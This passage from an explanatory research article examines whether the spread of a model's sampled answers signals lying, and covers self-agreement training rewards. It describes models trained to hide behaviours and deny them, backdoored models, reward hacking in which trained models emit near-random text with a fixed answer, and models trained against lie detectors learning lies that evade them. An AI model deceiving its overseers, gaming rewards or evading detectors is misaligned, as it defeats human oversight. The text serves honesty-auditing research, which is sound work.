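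It isn't clear how much the backdoored answers would vary. Asad and colleagues included a model if it was right on at least 90% of normal questions and on no more than 60% of triggered ones. A model at the 60% limit could always get the same 40% of questions wrong and the rest right, or it could get every question wrong 40% of the time. The average entropy would be 0 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, where the model would look as if it were guessing.

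### Detectors on models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on two kinds of lie. The first test used 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that lied because of their prompts. The second used 13 model organisms, which were trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. In the first test, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The three detectors that read internal activity or token probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 in that test on the base models of the 13 organisms.

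| Detector | What it reads | Median balanced accuracy on trained liars |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability classifier and Apollo probe | Probabilities of yes-or-no replies to unrelated questions (classifier); internal activity (probe) | 0.50 and 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity after a follow-up question about lying | 0.65 |
| Reasoning judge | The model's written reasoning | 0.82 |

The judge had an advantage because the researchers had verified the models' hidden beliefs by reading the same type of reasoning. None of the four detectors measures the spread of the answers.

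Spread would probably do badly on these models. For example, a model that treats every user as a woman denies knowing the user's gender. It also denies knowing the user's hair colour, which it really doesn't know. The first denial is a lie and the second is honest, but the model would probably give each one almost every time, so both would have little spread.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of several types of lie, showed that detectors transfer poorly from one type to another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that this happened particularly when a reader couldn't identify the lie from the conversation alone. Cooney and colleagues report that both older detector types performed near chance in many of its settings.

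Hopkins and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, tried to solve this by training detectors on more realistic lies. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect their own lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Larger models without this training often did better. For example, Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. The fine-tuned detectors seem to have learned the surface patterns of each setting, such as denying an ability or agreeing with the user.

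An earlier Anthropic study, from November 2025, had more encouraging results. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* describes a test on 32 model organisms. According to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, models that classified their own statements in a separate step detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. The self-evaluation baseline in Aletheia's Quest was close to chance, so success must depend heavily on the model, the type of lie and how the question is asked. Hopkins and colleagues found that models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves.

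### Should an auditor use spread?

Spread could be useful under the weak hope that Cooney and colleagues describe, which only requires it to correlate with bad behaviour. Measuring it requires no examples of lies and no access to a model's internal activity. It should help most with models that lie only some of the time or invent a different story each time.

The spread of a model's answers could also add information to its reported belief in them. If a model gives the same answer in every sample but rates it as probably false, a fixed lie is a more plausible explanation than a guess. If its answers vary and it rates them all as doubtful, a guess is more likely, although improvised lies would produce the same pattern. Neither test would detect a backdoored model that repeats one falsehood and reports high belief in it.

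The main danger is that an auditor may treat agreement among a model's answers as a sign of honesty. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 880 are true, 100 are wrong guesses and 20 are lies. A filter that removes answers with high spread keeps 90% of the true answers, 20% of the guesses and 95% of the lies, because most of the lies are consistent.

| | True answers | Wrong guesses | Lies | Accuracy | Lies as a share of all answers |
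|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 880 | 100 | 20 | 88.0% | 2.0% |
| After filtering | 792 | 20 | 19 | 95.3% | 2.3% |

The remaining answers are more accurate, so people may trust them more, but a slightly larger share of them are lies. Lies also make up 49% of the remaining false answers, up from 17% before filtering. The filter removes about 17% of all other answers, so it reduces the share of lies only if it removes more than 17% of the lies. Nobody knows whether real lies vary enough for the filter to remove that many.

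The most dangerous lies may be especially stable. Cooney and colleagues argue that a model may need to maintain a harmful goal across many conversations to pursue it without being caught. Such a model would have good reason to give consistent answers. Smith and colleagues cite the common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely hard to distinguish from an honest model by its behaviour. This objection applies to repeated sampling, which is a behavioural test. High spread can still justify a closer look, but consistent answers alone shouldn't be enough for a model to pass an honesty audit.

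Measuring spread is more reliable for checking whether an apparent lie is just random variation. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled a response sycophantic, meaning that the model had told the user what they wanted to hear, whenever its answer moved towards the user's opinion. Many of these changes were probably random. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, whatever the user thinks. If someone asks once without a hint and once with a hint that favours B, the answer will change from A to B in 21% of cases, although the hint has no effect. It will also change from B to A in 21% of cases, but those changes aren't labelled sycophantic because they move away from the user's opinion. Sampling both versions of the question many times would show whether the hint had changed the proportions.

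## What happens when models are trained towards agreement with themselves?

Measuring agreement among a model's answers requires no answer key, so it is useful both to overseers and to developers who have run out of questions with known answers and need another training reward. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can increase its reward by finding the right answer more often, or by settling on one answer whether or not it is right.

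### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the majority vote into a reward:

1. Take a question without a known answer and sample 64 responses.
2. Find the most common final answer.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the model so that rewarded responses become more likely, using 32 of the responses.
5. Repeat, with new votes from the updated model.

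They call this test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the same questions it is tested on, but without seeing the answers. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after training. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are sets of maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
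| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Some of these gains probably have little to do with better mathematical ability. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B correctly answered 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 33% of the problems three levels harder. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged more than 2,300 tokens. After training on those problems, it answered 71% of them correctly and used about 620 tokens. It could probably already solve many of them and learned to finish its answers properly.

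Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, made semantic entropy the training target. Their method, EMPO (entropy-minimized policy optimization), groups the sampled responses by meaning and rewards each one with its group's share of the samples. If seven out of ten responses mean G12C and three mean G12D, each of the seven gets a reward of 0.7 and each of the three gets 0.3. Training on this reward makes large groups grow, which lowers the entropy.

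Training on 20,000 maths problems raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths tests from 30.7% to 48.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key reached 46.8%. On the MMLU-Pro exam, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 32.1% to 50.1%, but including five worked examples in its prompt gave most of that gain without any training, raising accuracy to 46.8%. When Zhang and colleagues allowed many attempts per maths problem, the original model caught up with the trained one. They conclude that training mostly made the model better at selecting solutions it could already produce.

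### A toy case

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. In a vote among 64 samples, the wrong answer wins about 93% of the time. Each time it wins, training the model towards the winner makes the wrong answer more common and so more likely to win the next vote.

| Wrong answers | Average EMPO reward | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
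| 60% | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The reward rises and the entropy falls from 0.67 nats to 0, while the error rate rises from 60% to 100%. Someone who watched only the spread would think the model had learned the answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that training on the majority reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is true.

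If the right answer has the 60% share instead, the same training removes the errors. Majority rewards can therefore raise overall accuracy while making the spread useless as a warning sign. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each of 100 questions, and training on one question doesn't affect the others. It gives the right answer 90% of the time on 50 questions, 60% of the time on 30 and 40% of the time on 20. Its accuracy is 71%. The last two groups both have an entropy of 0.67, so a person who checked the less certain half of the questions would check all 20 in the last group. After training, accuracy is 80%, but the entropy is 0 on all 100 questions, so the spread no longer distinguishes the 20 errors from the correct answers.

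He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this process sharpening. They analysed rewards that models generate for themselves, including votes, entropy and token probabilities, and concluded that all of them amplify a model's initial preferences. This helps if the model's initial confidence matches its correctness, but fails badly if it doesn't.

### Why wrong votes can still help

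In the toy case, accuracy can't rise above the share of questions on which the majority answer was right at the start. Some models have exceeded that limit. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than a vote among 64 answers from the original model.

Part of the explanation is that a wrong vote does less damage when the answers are scattered. Suppose ten responses are all wrong and the most common answer appears only twice. Two responses are wrongly rewarded, but the other eight correctly get nothing, so 80% of the rewards are right. On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. In the toy case, a vote for the wrong answer makes every reward wrong, because it rewards all the wrong responses and none of the right ones. Majority rewards therefore give the most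 reinforcement to errors that repeated sampling can't detect.

Training on one question also changes the model's answers to others, because they all share the same weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. On 76 questions where the majority of Qwen3-4B-Base's answers was wrong, training on the votes for the whole batch still pushed the model towards the right answer 82% of the time.

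Whether majority rewards work depends on whether the errors have something in common. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the model updates produced by wrong labels and by an answer key (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). When they flipped 20% of the correct labels at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. When they chose which labels to flip by response length, it fell to 0.29 at 20% and −0.13 at 31%. The errors in real majority votes on maths problems behaved like the random flips. The researchers expect majority rewards to fail where errors are shared, as with popular misconceptions, but they didn't train a model on such questions.

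Even on maths, training on the votes increased the model's agreement with itself more than its knowledge. Over 20 training steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 rose by 24 points, but the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training with an answer key brought the vote's accuracy to 84.5%. The full training runs used only one model, so the size of this gap may differ for other models.

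### Collapse in longer training

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for longer. They rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching the majority of 32 responses and measured its accuracy on three maths tests it hadn't trained on. Accuracy roughly doubled at first. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply as the reward jumped.

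The model had learned to agree with itself more simply, by writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is worse than the toy case, in which the model at least settles on an answer it already favoured for that question. A measure of spread would have rated the collapsed model as almost perfectly certain.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), voting accuracy fell sharply in three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. He and colleagues report that accuracy rose and then fell with every self-generated reward they tested, and that the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on technical settings. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen models trained on maths and science with self-generated rewards also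 improved on new problems, while Llama models generally didn't. Llama did improve in the table above, but that test used the questions it had trained on.

Training on a small set is more stable. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it soon gave the same answer to each problem almost every time, and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training then stops by itself, because there is nothing to reinforce when all responses earn the same reward. The model still keeps the answers it has converged on, including the wrong ones.

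Several remedies delay or prevent the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** A small set of questions with known answers shows when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues needed only 1% of the DAPO problems for this.
- **Fixed labels.** They also took the votes from the original model once and never updated them. Training became stable, with similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found a drawback, however: fixed labels gave much less of the useful update than fresh votes did.
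- **Easier questions.** Training on the third of the DAPO problems with the clearest majorities delayed the collapse considerably.
- **Rewording.** *Co-rewarding* also uses votes on a reworded version of each question, and its voting accuracy remained stable.
- **Outside checks.** *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from one round to the next, and uses tools to check the answers.

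Only the first and last remedies add information about what is true. The others make it harder for the model to agree with itself for trivial reasons, but a misconception that it repeats under every wording would still receive the full reward.

### Looking for labels that fit together

Agreement can also hold between answers to different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used it to label thousands of claims as true or false without an answer key. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that a base model can predict from one another:

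1. Give random labels to about eight examples.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of all the existing labels.
3. Fix contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked true.
4. Keep the new label if it improves the total score. If it doesn't, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, then train the model on the finished labels.

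The score is

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I,

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, I is the number of contradictions and α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the second part, the search could succeed by marking everything true.

Training this way gave results close to training on correct labels and better than training on labels from ordinary human annotators. The experiments used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for the other two tasks.

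| Task | Comparison labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions | 78.1% (answer key) | 77.0% |
| Judging claims from TruthfulQA | 92.0% (answer key) | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better assistant reply | 65.5% (human annotators) | 68.0% |

The researchers also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average it matched an assistant trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

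The TruthfulQA result is notable because repeated sampling misses a misconception that a model always repeats. ICM looks for a single idea that explains the labels of all the claims, rather than judging each claim separately, and truth may be such an idea even when some of the claims are popular errors. But the most coherent idea could be something else, such as what an average person believes. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes ICM and related methods as selecting the answers with the shortest description under the pretrained model, and the true answers aren't guaranteed to have the shortest description.

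Wen and colleagues deliberately produced one such failure. They asked the model to pick the better of two poems, but counted a poem as better only if it mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. This failure was inevitable and harmless, but labels that were coherent and plausible yet tracked the wrong property would be more dangerous.

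Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used Llama 3.1 base models and several methods that need no labels for the task at hand. Some find a "truth" direction in the model's internal activity. Another repeatedly prompts the model to label examples, including earlier labels in the next prompt. They didn't run ICM, but earlier work had found that this prompting method produces similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

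| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Something stands out more than truth | The prompt mentions a character who agrees with one of two maths solutions |
| One label dominates | 99% or 100% of the computer commands in the training set are safe, and the model must learn to spot malicious ones |
| Some questions have no factual answer | The data mix maths solutions with political opinions |

No method was reliable on all three challenges. Most methods classified politicians' statements by political leaning when the prompt asked whether the statements were true. On the mixed data, many were at least as confident about political opinions as about maths, and the repeated prompting method ended up marking every liberal answer as correct. Combining several unsupervised probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only sometimes.

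The accompanying blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warns that such failures can go unnoticed. People would use these methods mainly where they have no answer key, so nobody would see that the labels had shifted from tracking truth to tracking politics.

### Training a model to express doubt

A developer can also use disagreement to create training examples. The developer samples the original model several times on each question. If the answers scatter, the developer trains the model to say "I don't know" or to give an answer with a stated doubt, and otherwise leaves the answer alone. Because the labels come from the model as it was before training, this method doesn't reward the model for hiding disagreement later.

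In the SimpleQA experiment with GPT-5, withholding inconsistent answers removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and one seventh of the right ones. A model that learned to follow this rule exactly would get the same results from a single response. Rewarding calibration over the meanings of answers instead teaches a model to reflect its doubt in its probabilities. This reduced calibration error in the tests described earlier, but it needs an answer key, which the "I don't know" labels do not.

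The 100 questions from the toy example illustrate the downside of abstention. Suppose the model learns to decline the 50 on which its usual answer has a share of only 60%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| Trained on majority rewards | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Trained to decline when divided | 45 | 5 | 50 |

If a right answer gains one point, abstention training beats majority training only when a wrong answer loses more than about 2.3 points. A wrong drug dose would be that serious, but a wrong answer in a pub quiz perhaps would not. Abstention training also can't remove a misconception that the model repeats every time, because its samples all agree.

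The developer should also exclude "I don't know" from any vote. If it counted as an answer, a model could earn the full majority reward by declining every question. A monitor should likewise count refusals separately, since ten refusals have an entropy of 0, the same as ten matching answers.

### Training against a detector

Lie detection offers a close parallel. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, studies what happens when a lie detector helps decide which responses earn a reward. Simulated human raters preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time if the detector missed the lie, but preferred the truth 88% of the time if the detector flagged it. The researchers then trained Llama 3 models on these preferences. The models could respond by becoming honest or by telling lies that the detector missed.

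Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **The detector caught most lies.** When it caught more than 80%, the trained models lied less than 25% of the time. When it caught 60–70%, models trained with reinforcement learning lied more than 85% of the time.
- **The model couldn't search for evasions.** Reinforcement learning lets a model try out its own responses and discover which lies succeed. Models trained with DPO on fixed pairs of responses lied about half as often.
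- **The model stayed close to an honest original.** With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model reduced lying from as much as 95% to as little as 25%.

The models that still lied nearly always did so without setting off the detector. A clean result from a detector used in training is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

A spread measure used as a reward does badly on all three conditions. It misses every error that the model repeats consistently. Majority and entropy rewards are computed from the model's own samples, so the model can learn whatever makes those samples agree. Staying close to the original model helps only if the original is right. In the toy case, the model starts with 60% on the wrong answer and 40% on the right one. Moving to the wrong answer every time gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, while moving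 to the right answer every time gives ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. A penalty on change is therefore smaller when the model commits to its error than when it corrects it.

A developer who wants to use spread for oversight should therefore keep it out of the reward. They should also avoid choosing between training runs by which has the least spread, since this also selects for self-agreement, only more slowly. These precautions protect the signal only partly, because ordinary post-training can still make answers agree for reasons unrelated to truth. Saving samples from before training also helps. If a model's answers to a question used to vary and are now always the same, someone should check the current answer against a source outside the model.
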